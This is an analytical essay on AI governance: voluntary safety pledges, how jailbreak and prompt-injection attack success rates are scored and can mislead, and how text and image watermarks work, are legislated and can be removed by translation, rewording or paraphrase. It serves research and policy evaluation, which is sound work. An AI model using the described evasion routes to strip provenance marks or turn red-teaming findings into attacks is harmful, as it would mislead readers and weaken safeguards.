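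Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell wrote in 2012 about "decoupling", a gap between what an organisation professes and what it achieves. For example, a company may promise to red-team its models and never do it, or it may red-team every model though no one has shown that this reduces harm. Bromley and Powell thought the second kind of decoupling was becoming more common as organisations came under pressure to account for themselves.

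Their distinction explains what the scoring study could detect. Wang and colleagues could tell when a company had published no sign of red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 100% on that commitment, but the score does not show whether their testing made anyone safer. The outside testers described a similar gap when they said they never learned what had happened to their findings.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute comes closest to making this argument about the pledges. It uses the White House commitments as one example of efforts that concentrate on models, and warns that companies could make progress on AI risks through such efforts without much effect on harm in the world. It compares these efforts with the $14.5 billion flood-control system built around New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. A broken levee was only one cause of the storm's nearly 1,400 deaths. Weak public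 services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed, and a better levee does not fix those problems.

Drawing on work by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, the essay argues that companies fit new duties into their existing routines and staff. An AI company employs many people who can test a model and few who can study what happens in a school or a clinic, so it will tend to meet a duty to manage risk by testing models. This explanation is simpler than the garbage can model and probably explains more. But the essay does not measure how much harm the pledges prevented. It also acknowledges that some scholars see no realistic alternative to relying on companies, because governments have far less expertise and money.

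### The case for agreeing on means first

None of this proves that the White House should have waited. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in an essay on "muddling through" that officials can seldom rank their values before they choose a policy. Instead, they compare a few options close to what already exists, take a small step and correct it later. On this view, a good policy is one that people can agree on, even if they want it for different reasons. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress could vote to extend it because they wanted to strengthen federal welfare programmes, and conservatives could do so because they wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions.

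The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such settlements "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. If one person wants to save an endangered species out of a duty to nature and another because it might yield a medicine, they can support the same law without settling who is right. Sunstein thought this lets people with deep disagreements live together and treat one another with respect, though he accepted that a fuller theory is sometimes necessary.

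This is a strong defence of the pledges. Seven competing companies and a government would have needed a very long time to agree on which dangers of AI matter most. People worried about discrimination and people worried about biological weapons could both support red-teaming, and the promise mentions both dangers. The White House also presented the pledges as temporary. Its announcement of the additional signatories, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls them a "bridge to government action".

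Delay also has drawbacks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government which waits for strong evidence of harm may never get it, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are difficult to study. Tobacco companies spent years exploiting calls for more research. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what a developer may do, which are like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how it goes about its work, which are like a requirement for nutrition labels. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. The paper lists 15 measures of the second kind for AI, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content.

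Casper and colleagues' argument supports the tools in the pledges better than it supports the pledges themselves. They want legal requirements, because a company that discloses voluntarily can choose only what makes it look good, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down. Although they favour early action, they also want a way to judge success, and they criticise a rival set of policy milestones as "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when the milestones had been met.

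The defence works only when one design serves everybody's purpose. Old-age insurance pays the same pension whatever legislators' reasons for supporting it were. Among the 2023 promises, rewards for outsiders who report faults come closest to this, because a company needs to hear about a fault whether it concerns bias or hacking. Red-teaming and watermarking need different designs for different purposes, so somebody has to choose between the purposes. Usually whoever builds the tool will make that choice, without any public argument.

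It also fails if nobody revisits the question. Lindblom's small steps are safe only because people notice and correct mistakes, which they can't do without some idea of what would count as one. The commitments had no review date and were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The executive order that might have led to such regulations lasted less than 15 months. Public reporting fared better than the other promises, since the European Union and California have put reporting duties into law. Companies made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

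A government can state a goal before it has evidence. Even if it does not know whether language models help untrained people make biological weapons, it can write down that it wants to find out, which comparison would settle the question, and what it will do if the answer is yes. That would have added perhaps a page to the commitments, and the companies could still have signed them that summer.

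## Attack success rates: when red-teaming results became scores

Improving a model's performance on red-team tests, as the 2023 executive order envisaged, requires scoring the results. The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals that an attack achieves according to a judge. The judge is sometimes a person but more often a program, such as a keyword search, a trained classifier or another language model.

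Red teams traditionally reported examples. A developer can fix a fault after seeing one good example, but examples can't show whether this year's model is harder to attack than last year's, and a folder of transcripts is little help to a customer choosing between two models. Once programs could write the attacks and judge the answers, counting successes became easy. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR).

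Companies and governments now use these rates to rank models. Cisco ran an automated attack on 50 prompts from a public collection called HarmBench. SecurityWeek reported success rates of 100% against DeepSeek's model, 26% against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models tested. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. The security service 0DIN converts the rate into a risk label. Its page *claude-fable-5* gives Anthropic's model an average attack success rate of 0.65%, or 33 of 5,049 probes, and labels it "Low Risk", though the risk surely depends on what those 33 answers contained.

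Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 26% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 40%, so Cisco's test can't establish that o1 was safer than the model at 36%. A larger test would settle that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on errors that adding prompts would not remove.

### What the number is supposed to measure

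Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare an ASR to the result of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Concluding that the new treatment is better also means making a claim about other patients and assuming that survival matters more than side effects or cost. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, but the researchers argue that red-teaming studies often make similar comparisons.

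They use a four-level framework to show where the comparisons go wrong. Two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, published it in 2001 for measuring things like democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had already adapted it to AI, using the example of a system that might produce text demeaning to social groups.

| Level | Demeaning text | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
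| Broad concept | Text that demeans people | Safety from misuse |
| Precise definition | Named patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease | A threat model |
| Test procedure | Annotators, their instructions and a rule for adding up their counts | A list of prompts, a method of attack and a judge |
| Number obtained | The total for a set of outputs | The ASR |

A threat model generally states who might cause which harm, by what means and with what resources. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts: a criterion for what counts as success, the range of harmful requests that matter, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Together these define α, the probability that an attack succeeds. Nobody can observe α directly, so the ASR estimates it, using a list of prompts in place of the full range of requests and the judge in place of the true criterion.

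Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. The definition then exists only inside the test procedure, where few people except engineers can argue with it. If researchers wrote the definition down separately, a person with a disability could point out, for example, that its list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

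Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, unlike a two-year survival rate and a three-year one. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must accurately reflect its own probability. Precise measurement guarantees neither, since a tester could define an unsafe answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly. Most jailbreak studies use a more sensible definition that treats any refusal as safe, but this can also miss what people care about.

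### One try against 392

Their first example is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one, GCG, on a version of Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

The two figures came from different calculations. GCG got one answer to each prompt, while the new method collected 392. A scoring program picked the most promising of these, and the prompt counted as a success if the judge accepted that answer. This is close to counting a success if any of the 392 succeeded.

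The number of tries matters a great deal. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392 this is 1 − 0.99^392, so a method that works once in a hundred tries would score about 0.98 under the first calculation and 0.01 under the second. The published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether GCG was the better method. GCG had gone through 500 candidate prompts for each goal, so judging 392 of those in the same way would have been a fairer test.

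Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study with 100 prompts and a range of model settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose sharply under some of them. Two settings can have the same average success rate on one try but very different rates over many tries. If 20 prompts out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% on one try and still 20% after 49. If every prompt instead has a 20% chance on each try, the rate on one try is the same, but after 49 tries nearly every prompt will have succeeded at least once.

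An elaborate attack can also look better than it is if it gets more tries than the baseline. In a large study of 17 jailbreaking methods, Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries but tested the unmodified prompts only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same unmodified prompts 50 times each on one Llama 2 model, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a new method should at least do better than repeating the unmodified prompts.

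It is reasonable to count repeated attempts, because a real attacker can try again. NIST concluded from its own experiments that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results. It is safest to report success rates for both a single attempt and many. VentureBeat describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, it never succeeded in 200 attempts. If each attempt on the graphical interface had been independent and had the same 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some of the attacks must therefore have been much harder than others, so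 the 200-attempt rate could not have been calculated from the single-attempt rate.

### Ten prompts about politics

Even with equal numbers of tries, an ASR means little if the prompts are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. They reported that jailbreaks in the "Political Activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

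Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed.

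Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model can do something. When asked if it could provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Llama 3 replied with a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. When asked if it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, it asked for more details. The one clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused to answer.

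A stricter reader could count more of the borderline cases, since the policy also forbade "facilitating" these activities, but the published rate doesn't show that this judgment is needed. The "Adult Content" category had similar problems. It included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts without a jailbreak, which could mean that the models were very unsafe or that most of the prompts were harmless.

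Attack success rates are also hard to compare across categories, because nobody has checked that the prompts in each category are equally hard to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the rates would make sense if testers drew each category's prompts from what people actually ask a deployed system, because the rates would then at least describe how often the system fails in ordinary use.

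### Two equally safe systems with different scores

The third example concerns the judge. Suppose a tester gets one answer to each prompt and has a program judge it. Four quantities matter:

- α is the true probability that an attack succeeds.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the probability that the judge counts a real success as a success.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the probability that the judge counts a real failure as a success.
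- E(ASR) is the expected ASR, meaning the average over many repetitions of the test.

The judge can count an answer as a success in two ways. A share α of the answers are real successes, and the judge recognises a fraction TPR of these. The remaining share, 1 − α, are real failures, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of these. Adding the two gives

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Suppose two systems are equally easy to attack, with α = 0.5, and a judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. The table shows the average results for 1,000 answers from each system if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

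| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Real failures that the judge counts | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Mistakes in total | 200 | 200 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the systems differ only in how the judge handles their answers. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

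A tester who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula to α = (E(ASR) − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship to safety thresholds, estimating the judge's error rates from a small set of answers with known correct labels. If a developer tolerates a true failure rate of 5% and uses the judge from the System B column, the threshold for the measured rate is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%. A developer who compared the measured rate directly with 5% would reject even a system that never failed, because the judge would still label 30% of its answers as failures.

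Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a judge that followed fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

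### How much the judge matters in practice

Wan and colleagues tested this by giving eight judges from the research literature the same answers. Under one type of attack, a human reader found practically the same success rate for Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). Six of the judges also gave the two models similar rates. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, though that gap may be chance, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The moderation tool had flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the human reader considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool was given only the answers, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can resemble harmful content.

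Other disagreements came from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Researchers seldom say which view they take. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger effect. One family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword search for refusals, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers only restated the request. Changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two other attacks, whose success rates went from 64% and 32% to 16% and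 66%. Differences this large are hard to dismiss, even though the experiment used only 50 prompts and no repeat runs.

Some researchers correct for false alarms by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack that looked strongest before this correction became the weakest after it. A similar correction in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cut the average vulnerability of a group of models from 0.528 to 0.278. The method does not account for successes the judge misses, so it suits judges that miss very few.

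Wallach and colleagues anticipate the objection that current tests are flawed but "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough for systems in such wide use. The objection has some merit when differences are large. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. If NIST's figures of 94% and 8% came from equally vulnerable systems, the judge must have been wrong about at least 43% of the answers from one of them. An error rate that high is hard to believe, so the difference is probably real, at least for the technique NIST used.

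Small differences in attack success rates are harder to interpret. The Decoder reports the results of a prompt injection test in which attackers had 15 attempts against each of Anthropic's recent models. They succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Mythos 5 in 2.6% and Fable 5 in 2.8%. Giving attackers the same number of attempts against each model makes the comparison fairer, but errors in 0.4% of cases would be enough to produce the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.

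### Proving that a fault exists

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming needs no success rate, because it is meant to prove that a fault exists or to find one that nobody had thought of. If a tester gets working instructions for a weapon out of a model, the developer has something to fix whether it took one attempt or a thousand. People still have to agree that the answer is harmful, so a clear definition of harm remains useful.

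Problems arise when someone calculates a success rate from an exercise designed to find faults. NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded depended partly on who took part, which models they chose to attack and when they gave up.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that the kind of risk named in testers' instructions also changed what they found, about as much as the choice of model did. A low count for one kind of harm may therefore mean only that nobody asked the testers to look for it.

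### Proposals for reporting

*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, held that people generally should not compare ASRs across time, settings or systems. The later paper instead gives two conditions under which they can, which is more useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a model. Students can already read about both conditions in *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming from Stanford AIMS Lab.

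Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what they are measuring, make sure the underlying probabilities are comparable, check that the prompts are actually harmful, and publish the judge's error rates for each model and each attack method. The proposals that followed in 2026 mostly add details. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to say whether success means obeying the request or producing something that could cause harm, and to report the judge's exact instructions, version and cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues ask for equal numbers of attempts, with unmodified prompts getting as many as the attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, so that they can't continue until the result suits them.

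Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting a range of results, because most attacks come in many variants and researchers tend to publish the best. In one of their tests, the best variant succeeded on 81% of prompts and the average over 36 variants was about 16%. They summarise this with

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

which is 0 when all variants do equally well and close to 1 when only one of them works. Here it was 0.80. They also report union coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded, which in this case was 100%. Union coverage tells a defender something that the best variant can't, but it has the same weakness as the figure based on 392 tries. It can only rise as testers add variants, and each addition gives the judge another chance to make a false alarm. It makes sense only alongside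 the number of variants and the judge's error rates.

Official guidance has been slower to deal with red-teaming. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, makes defining a test's objectives the first step, but covers only automated benchmarks. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly left red-team testing out of its best-practice document. In August, NIST published another draft, which ANSI (2026) describes as a method for organisations to build their own assessments. Organisations would start from their objectives and the concepts they want to measure, then choose the tests.

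## Watermarking, 2022 to 2026: one technique asked to serve many aims

Watermarks are easier to measure than red-teaming. Designers embed the pattern that a watermark detector looks for, so they can calculate in advance how often it should flag human work by mistake, an advantage it has over the judges that score red-team attacks. But people have wanted the results for very different purposes.

A watermark in a picture or recording can consist of changes too small for anyone to notice. Readers see every character of a text, so a text watermark has to work through the choice of words.

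### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method that acts just before a model picks its next token. At that point the model has given every token in its vocabulary a score, which it will turn into a probability. The method then works as follows:

1. A program converts the previous token into a number, using a fixed recipe (a hash function) that always gives the same number for the same token.
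2. That number starts a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Anyone who knows the recipe and the generator can rebuild the lists later from the text alone, without access to the model.

The bonus has the most effect when the model has several likely next words. With δ = 2, it multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack" the model is almost certain to write "Obama". If "Obama" is red and starts at 99.9%, it stays above 99% after the other words get their bonus. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. It can mark a passage of only 16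 tokens, but it would sometimes prevent the model from writing "Obama".

To test a passage, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where

- T is the number of tokens in the passage;
- g is the number of those tokens that are green;
- γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, so γT is the number of green tokens to expect by chance;
- √(Tγ(1 − γ)) is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in that number;
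- z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green each time, and 130 of the tokens are green. The expected number by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. The detector would flag this passage because z is above 4, the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues use. Text written by a person who knows nothing about the lists should exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000. In their own test with 200-token passages, watermarked text averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of it. In most of the passages it missed, the model had repeated human text from memory and so had few choices to make.

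The formula slightly underestimates the rate of false positives. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that for 200-token passages with γ = 0.5, the actual false positive rate is higher than the theoretical one. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 20 times gets 20 green tokens, unless the detector counts each pair of words only once.

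### Signed records attached to a file

Developers also use provenance metadata, which is signed information about a file's origin, attached to the file but separate from its content. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA record can name the tool that made a picture and list later edits. The signature makes the record hard to fake, so metadata gives no false positives, as OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) points out. But anyone can remove the metadata, and people often do so by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the things that can destroy the record.

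A watermark can survive some of those changes but holds much less information. OpenAI now puts C2PA records on its images along with SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

Metadata works best for people who want to prove where something came from, such as news photographers. It is much less useful against people who want to hide the origin. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) note in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that missing metadata could be suspicious only if everyone attached it to everything, including ordinary photographs.

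### Different aims need different designs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues begin by listing problems: election manipulation by automated accounts, fake news, cheating on essays and coding assignments, and AI text that gets into the data for training new models. They then give criteria for a good watermark, such as working without retraining the model and being hard to remove without changing much of the text. These are proper success criteria, since a watermark could fail them, but they apply only to the watermark itself. A watermark could meet them all without preventing any cheating.

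The aims call for different designs, as this table suggests.

| Aim | Most costly mistake | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Punish an individual | Accusing someone innocent | Long texts, a strict threshold and a mark that nobody can forge |
| Keep AI text out of training data | Missing AI text | A lenient threshold, since discarding some human text does little harm |
| Inform readers | A missing or misleading label | A detector on each platform and a label that readers understand |
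| Stop fraud | Missing people who hide the origin | A mark that survives deliberate removal, on every model a criminal might use |
| Measure how much AI content circulates | Misjudging the error rates | Known error rates and a representative sample |

A numerical example shows how much the aim matters. Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 60% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 700 essays, or 7%. If p is the share that AI wrote, then

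0.60p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.07,

so p = 0.06 / 0.59, or about 10%. This is the same correction that testers can make for an unreliable judge of red-team attacks. The university now has a usable estimate. If the share was 3% a year earlier, it has good reason to change how it sets assessments.

The university cannot use the same result to punish the 700 students whose essays were flagged. Students wrote about 9,000 of the essays themselves, and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, or about 90. So about 13% of the flagged essays are the students' own work, and the detector doesn't show which ones. A stricter threshold of z > 4 would, in theory, produce less than one false accusation among 10,000 essays, but the university would miss more of the AI-written ones, especially if they were short or the students had edited them.

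Forgery matters much more for some aims than for others. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, give the example of someone who accuses a company of generating an offensive image and offers its watermark as evidence. Most watermarks cannot support that accusation, because an attacker with enough marked examples can learn to put the same mark on other images. Forgery matters much less to a company that uses watermarks to filter generated files out of its training data, since it would lose only a few usable files.

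### Why OpenAI held back its text watermark

OpenAI faced this choice of aims early. In an August 2024 blog post about a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, software developer Willison (2024) wrote that the company had had working prototypes of a text watermark for a couple of years. According to The Decoder, the detector was reportedly 99.9% effective with enough text.

In April 2023 OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. The Decoder wrote that business concerns probably explained the delay. It also quoted an internal warning that without a plan by the autumn, "we risk credibility as responsible actors".

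OpenAI gave other reasons in public. The watermark worked well against paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI worried that the mark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low rate of false positives would produce many mistakes across a very large volume of text.

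These are good reasons not to use a watermark to catch individuals. They are much weaker objections to filtering training data or estimating how much AI text a university receives, where a few errors matter little. A university can estimate the total without accusing any student, including those writing in a second language. The commercial objection applies to all these uses, because users might leave regardless of what OpenAI intended to do with the results.

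OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House covered only audio and pictures, so the company was free to hold back its text watermark. For two more years, it decided that the watermark wasn't worth releasing.

### What 43 bills and laws required

Meanwhile, legislators were proposing rules for marking AI content. Fábrega and colleagues searched for American and European legislation published from January 2022 to 3 January 2025 and found 43 documents. Seven had become law, and most of the others had lapsed when a legislative session ended.

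Of the 43 bills, 20 applied to AI content in any setting and 23 to particular uses. Twenty-six of the bills put the duty on the people who use AI, and elections were by far the most common subject. A law that requires a campaign to label an AI-generated advertisement has a fairly clear goal, because it specifies that the label is for voters in an election.

The 14 documents that place the duty on AI providers are much less specific. They all state requirements for a provider's output in general, without naming any context of use. Yet some answers, such as the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*, leave no room for a watermark because only one sequence of words is correct.

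It is also unclear who should read the marks. Only two of 14 documents that call for imperceptible marks mention a way of detecting them. Read literally, the others would let a provider comply with a mark that nobody can detect. The literal reading slightly understates the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to detect the output as artificial. But requiring that detection be possible does not settle who should run the detector or what they should do with the result.

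Five bills use the word "watermark" without defining it. A Pennsylvania bill defines it as a mark placed on an AI-generated image, simulation or video, and elsewhere requires the mark to cover 30% of the content. Such a mark would warn a viewer but would be useless to someone who wanted an invisible signal for filtering data.

Ten documents require marks that are hard to remove, and six of those require as much resistance as is technically feasible. Fábrega and colleagues point out that the most durable visible mark would hide the whole picture. A designer has to know the mark's purpose to decide which changes it should survive and how much quality to give up. No document mentions any other technical property, such as the rate of false positives. Seven bills would also forbid removing marks, which could make compressing a picture an offence.

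Most of these bills never passed, so the sample includes plenty of hasty drafting that a committee might have corrected. The pattern still matters because the two enacted laws that put the duty on providers, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942, both apply to AI content in general. Fábrega and colleagues advise legislators to ask exactly how marking content would help with the problem they want to solve. People committed fraud and plagiarism long before AI, and labeling AI content does nothing about cases where people don't use it.

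### The rules now in force

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that provides a generative AI system to mark its output, with an exception for very short text. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply and has about 190 signatories, according to New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools*.

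Article 50's marking duty applies equally to a news report and a personal poem. The article also contains a separate duty to disclose, which has a much clearer purpose. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* explains that the disclosure duty generally covers AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The disclosure duty therefore identifies a reader and a situation in which that reader might be misled.

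California's SB 942 took effect in the same week, after an amendment postponed it from January. It requires large providers to include hidden marks in their output and to give the public a free detection tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. The hidden mark must include details such as the date and time of creation. Fábrega and colleagues doubt that every watermark can hold that much, and text watermarks usually hold only a few bits. The amendment also requires large online platforms, from 2027, to tell users about provenance data they find in content.

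China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and marks in a file's metadata, and platforms must check for those marks. China's rules were the first of the three sets to connect the company that marks a file with the platform that shows it to people.

The European rules quickly changed what companies did. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies (Google, Meta and Amazon) that had deployed imperceptible watermarks. Anthropic has since signed the EU code and promised, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that models it launches in the EU on or after 2 August will mark their output from the first day. Its text watermark will be a version of SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

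OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reports the test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, because it allows less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. That result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 description of its earlier watermark as effective even against paraphrasing, though the two methods may differ.

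OpenAI will watermark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. Customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents these measures as a response to the AI Act and acknowledges that "views about their benefits and responsible uses are still developing". OpenAI is therefore introducing the tool while people are still discussing what it is good for.

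Some writers object to the watermark altogether. Anthropic promised on its original support page that the mark would not change the quality of Claude's answers. The technology blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) argues that a writing tool should not give up any clarity to embed clues about where a text came from. The green-list method does push a model towards some words for reasons unrelated to meaning. Newer methods can avoid this, and Susser and colleagues describe some whose output is provably indistinguishable from ordinary output to anyone without the key. Where a watermark does reduce quality, the people who bear the loss are usually not the people who want the mark.

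### Whether anybody sees the label

A hidden mark informs readers only if somebody checks for it and displays the result. Meta reads its own marks and some from other companies, and labels some of the AI content on its platforms, but it has no public detector. OpenAI has offered a public tool for images since May 2026 and for audio since July, but the tool detects only OpenAI's output. If it finds no marks, it gives no verdict, because the file may have lost them. A reader with a suspicious picture might have to try several companies' tools and still not learn whether AI made it.

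Wider access also makes a detector easier to defeat, because more people can test edits against it until the mark disappears. Susser and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the "detection dilemma". OpenAI's image tool is more widely available than its text detector. Restricting the text detector makes it harder to study and defeat, but it also means the detector cannot help an ordinary reader.

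A label can also mislead when the detector has worked correctly. In 2024 Meta labelled photographs as AI content because people had retouched them with AI tools. The label was accurate in that someone had used AI, but readers wanted to know whether the event in the picture had happened. Photographers and other users complained that the label made real pictures look entirely artificial, and Meta changed its policy.

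An audit of platforms should therefore check both whether labels appear and whether viewers understand them, since a platform might do well on the first and badly on the second. A researcher could upload marked pictures, lightly edited photographs and untouched ones, count how many of each kind are labelled, and then ask viewers what they think the labels mean.

### The charge of symbolic compliance

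In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue that watermarks risk becoming "symbolic compliance". A company can announce one, gain a reputation for responsibility and keep the details secret, so outsiders can't check whether it works. A strong watermark that outsiders can test would cost more and might drive users to competitors. The survey of ChatGPT users suggests that the worry about losing users was realistic.

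In a small test, they also used SynthID's text watermark on one of Google's open models, generated answers to five prompts, and had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each answer. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and in none of the ten rewritten versions.

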